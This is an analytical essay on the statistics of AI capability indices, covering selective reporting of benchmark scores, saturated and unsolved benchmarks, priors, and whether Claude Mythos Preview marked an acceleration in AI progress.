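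Exam researchers have the same problem with questions that candidates do not reach in time. These made up about 4% of the items in the 2006 round of PISA, an international school survey. *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Cognitive Diagnostic Assessments* cites earlier studies in which the estimates were biased whether researchers ignored these items or marked them wrong. CAISI avoids the ambiguity by giving every model the same token budget and defining ability as success within that budget.

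Refusals create a similar choice. When CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it used versions without their system-level safeguards, so that fewer refusals would be mistaken for inability. In a simulation inspired partly by safety refusals, Qu and colleagues hid every wrong answer on a random selection of items. This left only correct answers on those items, so no finite difficulty fits them. The standard program mirt failed to produce estimates even when few items were affected. Their own method still recovered the order of the abilities well, but a trend also depends on the gaps between models, which can be wrong even when the order is correct.

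### Publishing only the best results

Suppose a developer runs its new model on ten equally informative benchmarks whose difficulties are known from other models. The model's performance on each benchmark deviates randomly from what its ability predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Across all ten, these deviations average about zero. If the developer publishes only the five scores with the most favorable deviations, the expected average deviation is 0.37 logits. This raises the model's estimated ability by the same amount, which is 64 points on CAISI's scale, even though none of the published scores is false.

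Fit checks will not detect this bias, because omitting the low scores makes the five published scores more consistent with each other than all ten would be. Adding five scores from independent testers, on benchmarks chosen without regard to the results, would halve the error.

Selective publication also makes benchmarks look easier, because low scores are missing from the data. If every developer selected to the same degree, abilities that were too high would be indistinguishable from difficulties that were too low, and the gaps between models would stay the same. The trend changes only if selection becomes stronger or weaker over time. A developer that picks the best five of 20 benchmarks gains 0.61 logits, compared with 0.37 when picking from a smaller set, so a growing choice of benchmarks can by itself add to apparent progress.

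Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To offset this, it uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome. Its *Included benchmarks*, a list taken from the index's configuration, has 59 benchmarks, compared with 41 in its overview. Fourteen of the 59, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, rely on developers' own scores. Thirteen of those 14 date from before 2023, and the strongest models saturated most of the 14 long ago. Selective reporting therefore probably inflates older models' scores in the current index more than recent models' scores, which would make progress look slightly too slow.

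A published score can also be too high for reasons other than selection. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap, which is 0.42 logits on this benchmark, to different test settings. Repeating a published test can reveal settings that raised the score, but it can't reveal selection, because a model that is unusually good at a benchmark will do well on it again. Detecting selection requires running the benchmarks that the developer left out.

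### Evidence from publicised benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tested for this bias indirectly by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with ones they had not. The gap of 0.12 units could easily be due to chance, since the p-values averaged 0.22 when they compared it with the gaps between random groups of benchmarks.

A test with only 19 benchmarks could also miss a large effect. If the gaps between random groups follow a normal distribution, the average p-value implies that those gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in one direction or both. The true gap would have to be roughly 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

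The design is also better at detecting benchmarks that developers train for than at detecting individual scores that they withhold. A benchmark counted as publicised if just one developer had published a result on it, even if most of its scores came from other testers. The gap is an average over all models, so it could hide heavy selection by one developer.

DeepSeek may be such a developer. Its V4 Pro model looked about six months further behind on the suite CAISI had fixed in advance than on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on DeepSeek's benchmarks, but it scored 800 on CAISI's scale to Opus 4.6's 999, a gap of 1.15 logits.

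Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 199 points. It produced only 64 points in the example above. If DeepSeek had picked benchmarks by its lead over Opus 4.6, both models' deviations would affect the choice, and picking the best five of ten would account for about 91 points. Even then, the deviations would typically have to be about twice as large as in the example to explain the whole gap.

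Results on single benchmarks suggest other explanations. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's three mathematics tests and on the science problems in FrontierScience, and it was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. It was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking challenges, on PortBench and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It may be weaker at long agentic tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, in which case the two suites measured different mixtures of skills. Training on material close to public benchmarks could also contribute to the pattern, since PortBench and CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, but the hacking challenges are public and show almost as large a gap.

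Differences in scaffolds and token budgets are another possible explanation. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, so a basic error in running the model is unlikely, but that test involves no tools or long runs. Running DeepSeek's agentic benchmarks with CAISI's scaffold and budget would show how much the setup matters. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing the results, but its choice of five equally weighted domains still affects how far behind DeepSeek looks.

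A missing score isn't necessarily a low one. Z.ai published no cybersecurity benchmark results for its model GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity than it was overall.

### Filters and best-of-several scores

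Scores can also be missing because the people who build an index leave them out. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different thinking levels, Epoch AI keeps only the highest. This is meant to measure what the model can do at its best, but it also favors scores that were high by chance. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a random error of about 0.2 logits, so the best of four equally good settings will on average be 0.21 logits too high. A model with only one setting has no such bias. Recent models tend to offer more settings, so this rule probably makes the trend a little too steep.

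Luck matters less under Anthropic's rule, which picks the setting with the highest overall ability. With ten such benchmarks, each estimate of overall ability has a random error of about 0.06 logits, and picking the best of four settings raises the estimate by about the same amount.

Epoch AI's requirement of at least four scores between 10% and 90% has the opposite effect on the trend. Very weak models are more likely to qualify if good luck lifts enough of their scores above 10%, and very strong ones if bad luck keeps enough of theirs below 90%. The rule therefore tends to raise abilities at the bottom of the scale and lower them at the top. This affects only models near the limits, and a strong model can avoid the problem by taking harder tests. Although the rule depends only on recorded scores, the resulting gaps can't be ignored as data missing at random can, because the fit discards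 the scores that led to the exclusion.

The choice of models can matter before any such rule applies. A little over half of the models in the dataset of Ho and colleagues met Epoch AI's criteria for notable models. A model can qualify by achieving a state-of-the-art result, so the criteria somewhat favor models with unusually high scores. The starting date matters more. Including models from before 2023 lowered the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The lower estimate may reflect a real acceleration since then, but the early data are also too sparse to be reliable.

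### Filling the gaps

Imputation means replacing missing scores with estimates, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on its hacking challenges. In July, CAISI published the resulting 32% again in a table that gives margins of error for the other scores but not for this one. Even a complete run of the 285 challenges would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and the imputed score must be less certain than that. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no results on ExploitBench, and CAISI left that cell empty.

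An imputed score adds no new evidence about the model, because it is calculated from the ability and item difficulties already estimated. Adding it to the matrix as a real result would count the same evidence twice and make the error bars too narrow. Imputation also carries over any bias in the original scores. If a developer has published only its best results, the fit will predict good results for the rest.

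*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a study of how to shorten benchmarks, filled 47,521 missing cells, or 4.29% of a matrix with 18 frontier models. For most models it used a neural network trained on the recorded scores. For models held back to test the method, it filled remaining gaps with the model's own average, which assumes that the missing questions were of average difficulty. If a model averages 70% on the recorded questions but would have scored 40% on the missing ones, and those are 4.29% of all questions, filling the gaps this way makes its overall average 1.3 points too high. The error would be far larger in a matrix with as high a share of missing scores as Epoch's.

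### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to choose a suite of benchmarks in advance, run every model on all of it, and publish every result. CAISI comes close to this, but the approach is expensive, and the suite needs new tests as models improve. Adding these tests on a schedule, and running them on some older models too, keeps the results from influencing which models are tested on which benchmarks.

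For scores that already exist, an analyst can model which answers are missing as well as the answers themselves. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) gives each test taker a second trait, a tendency to leave items unanswered, and lets it correlate with ability. In an analysis of a test of mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension, *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) found that ignoring the missing answers changed the conclusions about how difficult the items were and which group each person belonged to.

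A version for AI developers could make the chance of publication depend on how far a score exceeds the model's prediction:

P(published) = σ(c + λe),

where e is the deviation in logits, c sets the overall rate of publication, and λ is the strength of selection. If λ is zero, there is no selection. The difficulty is that nobody outside the company sees e for the unpublished scores, so the estimate of λ depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the distribution of the deviations. With five scores per model, the data can hardly test that assumption.

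A more modest approach is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst tries several strengths of selection and checks whether the conclusion still holds. For the developer with ten benchmarks and deviations of 0.5 logits, the error grows as follows.

| Scores published (best of ten) | Ability too high by | CAISI points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.09 logits | 15 |
| 7 | 0.23 logits | 40 |
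| 5 | 0.37 logits | 64 |
| 3 | 0.53 logits | 93 |

A constant error from missing scores would not affect the slope of a trend. But if developers went from publishing nine out of ten scores to five out of ten over two years, the trend would rise by about 25 CAISI points a year even if the models did not improve. To check for this bias, an analyst can refit the scale without developers' own scores. If the slope barely changes, selective reporting is unlikely to be the cause of the trend, as long as enough independent scores remain to connect old models with new ones.

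## What can the scale say about models above its hardest items?

Even with no scores missing, a test reveals little about the ability of an AI model that solves almost everything on it. The Rasch and two-parameter formulas put no upper limit on ability, but the evidence about ability comes from the items, which provide almost none once a model's ability is well above the difficulty of the hardest item.

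### Scores close to 100%

Under the Rasch model, an item that an AI model has a 98% chance of answering correctly provides about a thirteenth as much information about its ability as an item it has a 50% chance of answering correctly (0.02 units against 0.25). To estimate ability with a standard error of 0.2 logits, an analyst needs 100 items at a 50% success rate, but almost 1,300 at 98%.

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows the loss in a simulation that kept the items fixed and raised the test takers' ability until a quarter of them answered every item correctly. Among the top fifth of test takers, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.55 to 0.28, and the number of distinct estimates fell from 369 to 43. A scale with an upper limit did no better, because no formula can separate test takers who gave identical answers.

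The three mathematics tests in the July 2026 assessment by CAISI have reached this point. PortBench, the program-rewriting benchmark, is included for comparison.

| AI model | OTIS-AIME 2025 (30 problems) | PUMaC 2024 (55) | SMT 2025 (58) | Average failures out of 143 | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.7 | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.6% | 95.5% | 97.8% | 4.2 | 41.7% |
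| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.5% | 97.7% | 95.0% | 4.3 | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.1% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 4.8 | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.1% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 5.3 | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview have equal scores in mathematics, although Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high on PortBench. The two may be equally good at mathematics, but these tests could not show a difference if there were one. At a success rate of 97%, one attempt at each of the 143 problems gives a standard error of about 0.49 logits, or 85 points on CAISI's scale.

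CAISI lists GPT-5.5's perfect score with a standard error of zero. The calculation gives zero because the results do not vary, so it does not show that the model's ability is known exactly. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would solve all 30, with one attempt at each, about 4% of the time.

Near the ceiling, a few faulty questions can also largely determine a model's estimated ability. Suppose all 143 problems have a difficulty of 0 and a model solves every problem that has a correct answer key. Its estimated ability is infinite if all the keys are correct, 4.96 if one is wrong, and 3.55 if four are wrong, so the estimate depends only on the number of wrong keys. If PUMaC 2024 had one problem that no model could get right, that problem would account for 40% to 80% of each model's failures on the test.

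*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that item response theory could delay saturation, because it captures differences on difficult items better than plain accuracy does. The delay lasts only as long as the best models still fail some items. Analysts can check how much room remains. Patel and colleagues find that no model gets full marks in every attempt on more than a small fraction of their benchmark's problems. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, 66 of the 250 tasks have an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability (95% interval 48 to 78). Tasks that no agent solved are automatically in this group, but the results cannot show how far above the agents' abilities they are.

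### Scores close to zero

A new benchmark that every AI model fails has the opposite problem, because its difficulty is poorly determined. Suppose the best model has an ability of 2.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and scores 2%. The two-parameter formula then puts the difficulty at 2.5 + 3.9/a, where a is the benchmark's slope. The difficulty is 3.8 if the slope is 3 and 6.4 if the slope is 1. At the historical rate of 0.55 units a year, the difference between these estimates is almost five years of progress.

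The slope must be estimated by comparing AI models, and at low scores that estimate depends on a few answers. If an older model with an ability of 2.0 solves one question in 100 and the best model solves two, the estimated slope is 1.4 and the difficulty is 5.3. If the best model solves four instead, the slope rises to 2.8 and the difficulty falls to 3.6, a drop equal to three years of progress.

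Ho and colleagues think that their fit overestimates the difficulty of benchmarks with low scores. Low scores show that a benchmark is not easy, but they are compatible with almost any higher difficulty. If every model scores exactly 0%, raising the difficulty always improves the fit a little, until the penalty on large parameter values outweighs the improvement. The estimate then depends on the strength of the penalty, which Ho and colleagues set at 0.1.

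The first successes on a benchmark can greatly change its estimated difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a fitted slope of 1.4 and a difficulty of 5.3, and a new model, with an ability of 3.0 on other benchmarks, scores 30% where the fit predicted 4%. A curve through the two latest scores has a slope of 6.1 and a difficulty of 3.1. A forecaster would have expected the best score to take five years to rise from 2% to 50% under the original fit, but a little over one year under the revised one.

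If a benchmark's difficulty is overestimated, the first model to do well on it can also get an inflated ability estimate. With the original slope and difficulty held fixed, a score of 30% alone would imply an ability of 4.7. A joint fit instead partly raises the model's ability and partly lowers the benchmark's difficulty. The ability estimate then tends to fall as more models succeed, so the newest point on a trend line is the most likely to change.

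### When the prior decides

When an AI model solves every problem, the prior determines how high its ability estimate goes, even on a long test. If the model solves all 143 problems of difficulty 0, a normal prior with mean 0 gives an ability of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1 and 5.5 with a standard deviation of 3. A tight prior also pulls the estimates for the strongest models towards the average of the others, which can make progress seem to slow.

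A flat prior avoids this pull, but it produces an average that depends mainly on where the analyst cut off the prior. If every ability between −50 and 50 is equally plausible beforehand, a perfect score leaves everything from about 5 to 50 almost equally plausible, and the average of that range is about 28. Epoch AI uses a prior with these limits, but it keeps models that answer everything correctly out of its index by requiring a minimum number of mid-range scores.

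Some analysts limit the parameters. In their audit for faulty items, Land and Bikel kept every difficulty between −2 and 2. Removing the upper limit lowered the accuracy of their list of the 200 most suspicious items by around 5%, but removing the lower limit made no difference. The upper limit suits an audit, but on a capability scale it would give every very hard item the same difficulty, and forecasters need to tell those items apart.

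### Adding harder items

The most direct way to extend a scale is to add harder items and run them on AI models that also took the old ones. Anthropic did something similar with a task in which an AI model speeds up the training of a small language model. On the original version, Claude Mythos 5 achieved a speedup of 69.6 times and Claude Opus 5 achieved 68.5. On a harder version that starts from already optimised code, Mythos 5 achieved 8.4 and Opus 5 achieved 14.2. The harder version revealed a clearer difference between the models, though a single task cannot show how far apart they are in general.

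The new items have to include some of intermediate difficulty to link the hardest ones to the old scale, and good hard items are scarce. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 before its release in June, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. METR concluded that these tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and that it would need to develop more hard ones to do so. In November, another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

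*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses transcripts of correct answers to predict a model's ability on harder items, since a strong model may solve an easy problem in a better way than a weak one. The study can check its predictions only against harder items with known parameters, so it cannot test the method on a model whose ability is above all of those items.

### Predicting difficulty without results

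If analysts could predict an item's difficulty before any AI model solved it, they could place new items above the current frontier. Exam designers also want to predict difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) notes that trying out new questions can take months and several thousand candidates. It also warns that some early methods that predict difficulty from a question's text may work poorly outside the subject they were developed for.

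Predictions of AI task difficulty from text have been only modestly accurate. *Messier* (2026) predicted the fitted difficulties of 9,299 agent tasks from their descriptions. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.51, only slightly better than the 0.47 for guessing each benchmark's average difficulty. For differences between tasks within a benchmark, they scored 0.30. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) standardizes difficulties separately within each benchmark, so its predictions can rank the tasks of a new benchmark but cannot show how much harder the whole benchmark is than an old one, which is the comparison needed to extend a capability scale.

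Human completion time is more likely to work across benchmarks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for a task. Ho and colleagues found a similar relation between their ability estimates and METR's time horizons, and it accounted for 85% of the variation. In their formula, each additional unit of ability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. A task that takes people ten times as long should therefore be about 0.6 units harder, which is a little over a year of progress.

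Both approaches fit the relation on tasks that some AI models already solve, then extend it to tasks that none can. The data don't guarantee that the relation stays linear for those harder tasks. A task may take people a month because it needs a difficult idea or because it has many routine steps, and the second kind may be much easier for an AI model. Predicted difficulties are therefore best treated as provisional values with wide error margins, and replaced when AI models first solve some of these tasks.

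### Human experts and stricter scoring

Human experts can solve some items that no AI model can, so their results can link those items to the existing scale. If a group of experts solves 90% of some old items and 50% of the new ones, the new items are about 2.2 logits harder for that group. The weakness of this link is that people and AI models have very different strengths, so the new items' estimated difficulty would depend heavily on whether the old ones were ARC-AGI puzzles or GPQA questions.

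Anthropic has used human effort to interpret scores that have no upper limit. In one task, an AI model makes a piece of code run faster. A 200-fold speedup counts as equivalent to eight hours of expert work, and a 300-fold speedup counts as 40 hours. Mythos 5 achieved a 431-fold speedup and Opus 5 a 449-fold speedup. The conversion to human effort stops at 300-fold, so these results show only that both models are past the 40-hour mark.

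An analyst can also keep the tasks and change the scoring rule. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for partial progress towards a working attack on a browser flaw. In the July system card, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits and Claude Opus 4.8 only two, but their average flag counts still differed, at 4.2 and 5.6. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 averaged similar flag counts (10.1 and 10.8) but differed more in complete exploits (99 and 132). Partial credit is more informative at the bottom of the scale, though counting only complete exploits may be more informative at the top.

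However, a stricter scoring rule does not always add information. Suppose an AI model has a 98% chance of solving an item, and the analyst counts a success only if the model solves it ten times out of ten. The chance of success drops to 82%, so the item no longer looks saturated. But the single pass-or-fail result carries 0.18 units of information about ability, while the ten attempts scored separately carry 0.20 in total. A new rule helps when it uses information that the old one left out, such as the quality of a solution.

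In September, Anthropic described such a change to a task in which AI models predict how well RNA sequences work and design new ones. Its earlier system cards reported how well the predictions matched across all sequences and the quality of the best design. Anthropic now also reports how well the predictions match for the top 5% of sequences and the quality of the median design, because these measures separate recent models better. Each new measure is a new item with its own difficulty, so an analyst has to rescore older models before using the measure in a trend. A measure chosen because it separates current models may also reflect chance differences or a skill that the rest of the scale does not measure.

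### The top of Anthropic's scale

In April 2026, Anthropic called the supply of benchmarks at the frontier "still a bottleneck". Most of the hundreds of benchmarks in its index had difficulties below Claude Mythos Preview's ability, and few were close to it, which made the estimate of that ability less certain. The intervals for the strongest models in later system cards have widened, mostly on the upper side.

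| AI model (system card) | AECI | Distance to lower limit | Distance to upper limit | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (June) | 158.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 | not given |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 67 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 40 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 46 |

We would expect this pattern near a ceiling, where results set a lower bound on ability but barely limit how high it could be. The number and choice of benchmarks also changed, so the ceiling may not be the only cause. However, Mythos 5.1 had more benchmarks than Opus 5, and its interval still has the longer upper side.

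Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities have become too easy in the same way. The company used to run a set of AI research tasks to rule out that a model could speed up AI development, reasoning that a model that failed them probably couldn't. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one task, so the results no longer provided evidence that the model lacked this ability. In July, Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, because it was saturated. By September, the company no longer ran the AI research tasks on its new model.

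### What a forecaster can assert

A forecaster can put a lower limit on the ability of an AI model that solves every calibrated item. If the model solves all of 30 independent items of the same difficulty, its success rate on such items is at least 90.5% with 95% confidence. Under the Rasch model, its ability is then at least 2.3 logits above that difficulty, or about 390 points on CAISI's scale. If it solves all of 300 such items, the lower limit rises to 4.6 logits. These limits assume that the answers have not leaked and that the Rasch curve still holds that far above the items' difficulty.

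A model that solves every item also ranks above any model that fails a substantial share of them. The size of its lead is unknown, as is its rank relative to another model that solves everything. A result on a new, harder task can show which of two such models is more capable without showing by how much. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

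A trend fit should treat such a model's ability as "at least this high" rather than as an exact value. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Suppose the lower limit is 162 and models typically deviate from the trend line by 2 points. If a line predicts 158 for the release date, the chance of an ability of 162 or more is only 2%, so the observation is strong evidence against that line. Lines that predict 170 and 180 both put that chance at nearly 100%, so the observation cannot distinguish rapid progress from extremely rapid progress.

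The forecaster also cannot use the scale to show that the model is below some higher level of ability. Anthropic and METR concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace human AI researchers, but they relied on evidence other than the scale. Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's daily use of the model, and METR had seen it misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in a research task.

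## How fast has measured ability grown with time and training compute?

Analysts estimate a growth rate by fitting a least-squares line to AI models' estimated ability against release date. They usually include only frontier models, those with a higher estimated ability than every earlier model.

### Which models belong on the line

The estimated growth rate depends on which models the analyst includes. Suppose a developer releases a new flagship every six months for two years, and each is 0.3 units better than the last. From the third release on, the developer also offers a small, cheap model 0.5 units below each flagship. A line fitted to the five flagships rises by 0.60 units a year. A line fitted to all eight models rises by 0.46 units a year, although the small models improve as fast as the flagships.

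A forecaster who wants to know what the best AI can do should use the frontier. But choosing the highest estimates favors those that are too high by chance. If one model's ability estimate is 0.2 units too high and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, better models released over the next four months will not appear on the frontier. If estimates have a random error of 0.1 units, the highest estimate among three equally able models will be 0.08 units too high on average, and among ten it will be 0.15 units too high. A growing number of releases therefore makes the trend slightly too steep.

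An analyst can also draw a frontier for the whole industry, one country or one company. A company's frontier has few points and rises in larger steps, so a single release can change its slope a lot.

### The 2025 estimate and the bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues found that ability at the industry frontier grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the size of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The ten most able models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress.

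Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the current ECI, so 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 13 ECI points a year. This conversion is approximate because the current index uses more data and a different fit.

Extending the line gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Three years of growth would add 1.35 units at the low end of the confidence interval and 2.0 at the high end, a difference of more than a year of progress at the central rate. The interval covers only uncertainty in the slope and assumes that the growth rate stays constant.

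To look for a bend, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments that meet at a date τ:

C = c + s₁t before τ, and C = c + s₁τ + s₂(t − τ) after it.

The fit estimates the date of the bend, τ, along with the slopes before and after it. It put the bend in spring 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of two set for an acceleration. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speedup. The two series include many of the same models, so they are not fully independent evidence.

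Many people attribute the faster growth to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024, some months after the estimated bend, but with so few frontier models, the estimated date could easily be wrong by that much. The shift towards mathematics and coding benchmarks, described earlier, could also have made growth look faster.

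Ho and colleagues also tested a straight-line forecast from the start of September 2024, a date they chose as about the worst moment for such a forecast. They fitted a line to the frontier models released up to then and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated the models that followed, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

A one-year test is lenient, though. A forecaster who expected growth of 0.352 units a year when actual growth was 0.689 would be only 0.34 units too low after one year. After three years, the forecast would be 1.0 units too low, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

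### How well can an analyst detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated benchmark scores. In the simulation, growth in ability suddenly becomes two, four or eight times as fast while benchmark difficulty keeps rising steadily. They estimated the abilities from these scores, fitted the two segments, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

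With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. An alarm is therefore weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a forecaster's probability of a doubling from 10% to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method, together with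 other evidence, to decide when to investigate further.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic applied a similar test to its own models, using its version of the index (the AECI). It included only models that advanced the company's frontier and tried placing the bend at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview. The slope after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series.

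The range is wide because the later segment is short. Suppose growth is steady at s points a year, and then one model lands J points above the line. If the later segment starts on the line and ends at that model T years later, the ratio of the slopes is

1 + J/(sT).

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a slope of 13.6 points a year for the models up to Opus 4.6, and puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. For this same jump, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 3.6 if the later segment covers two months, 2.1 if it covers four and a half months, and 1.4 if it covers a year. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, about five months (5.8/13.6 of a year), is a more stable measure because it doesn't depend on the length of the later segment.

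Anthropic checked that the ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a bend in the trend when it first appears. But Anthropic acknowledged that the trend has few data points and that Mythos Preview's score has large error bars.

### Did AI cause the jump?

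The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, which the company interprets as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not show such an acceleration, and gave four reasons.

First, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said AI models had not helped significantly. This is its most direct evidence, but the details are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and the reviewers it briefed. Second, the jump reflects work done with earlier models, so it is not evidence of how much Mythos Preview will speed up research. Third, several early reports of major research contributions by the model turned out to involve smaller contributions or cases where the model carried out a human's plan.

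The fourth reason rests on a survey in which technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean of their answers). Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

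If progress grows as a power of productivity, this estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold productivity gain would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. With an exponent of 0.4 the factor would be 1.7, and with 0.5 it would be 2. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on both employees' guesses about their own productivity and an exponent that nobody has measured well.

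If Mythos Preview had started a self-reinforcing acceleration, later models should have risen further and further above the old trend. In June, Anthropic reported a score of 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview, and interpreted this as the old trend line shifted up by a single jump. The releases were nine weeks apart, so the gain corresponds to about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. METR's pre-release testing also suggested a roughly on-trend advance.

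Two estimates cannot establish a slope this precisely. If growth had doubled, the expected gain over nine weeks would have been 4.7 points instead of 2.4. That difference is smaller than the 95% margins on the two estimates, which are about 3 and 4 points. The two models share many benchmarks, so some of the error cancels out, but probably not enough to rule out a doubling.

Anthropic also pointed to its automated research tasks, which showed steady progress. One of these tasks, speeding up the training of a small language model, shows how a change in setup can easily look like acceleration. Mythos Preview's published speedup was 42.4 times, so Mythos 5's speedup of 69.6 times would have looked 64% better. But the earlier runs had used a mixture of processors. When Anthropic reran the task on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview reached 60.8 times, so the real improvement was 14%.

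In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first model in its Opus line to score above the old trend. It called the picture "not conclusive" and did not regard the score as a further acceleration. Opus 5 had the highest estimate so far, but its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the error, so Anthropic classed it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope calculation. This is reasonable, but it shows that deciding which models count as "frontier" involves a lot of discretion.

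Anthropic also slightly changed its description of its internal measures, calling the speedup from AI "well short" of a sustained doubling in June and "short" of one in July. In both months it said that AI was helping mainly with engineering and less with research judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 was right on the trend of the Mythos models. In the September fit, it scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5, released about three months earlier, so growth was roughly 10 points a year. The evidence so far fits one large jump followed by growth at about the old rate better than a continuing acceleration.

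### A larger jump in cybersecurity

A general index can hide faster growth in a single subject. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) fitted a separate scale to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. The best models' scores on this scale had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

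Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI found two explanations for this view. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the first comparisons also relied on nearly saturated benchmarks. The gap became clear on newer ones, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

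Epoch AI had to adjust some inputs to the scale. In ExploitGym, a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the benchmark's creators estimate that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. Otherwise, a model that solved everything solvable would seem to have much room for improvement. Epoch AI found that the results were not sensitive to the choice of ceiling, provided it was at least 50%. It also had to leave out one result that favoured Mythos Preview, because the UK's AI Security Institute had not published the average number of steps, which the scale requires. In that result, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it at all.

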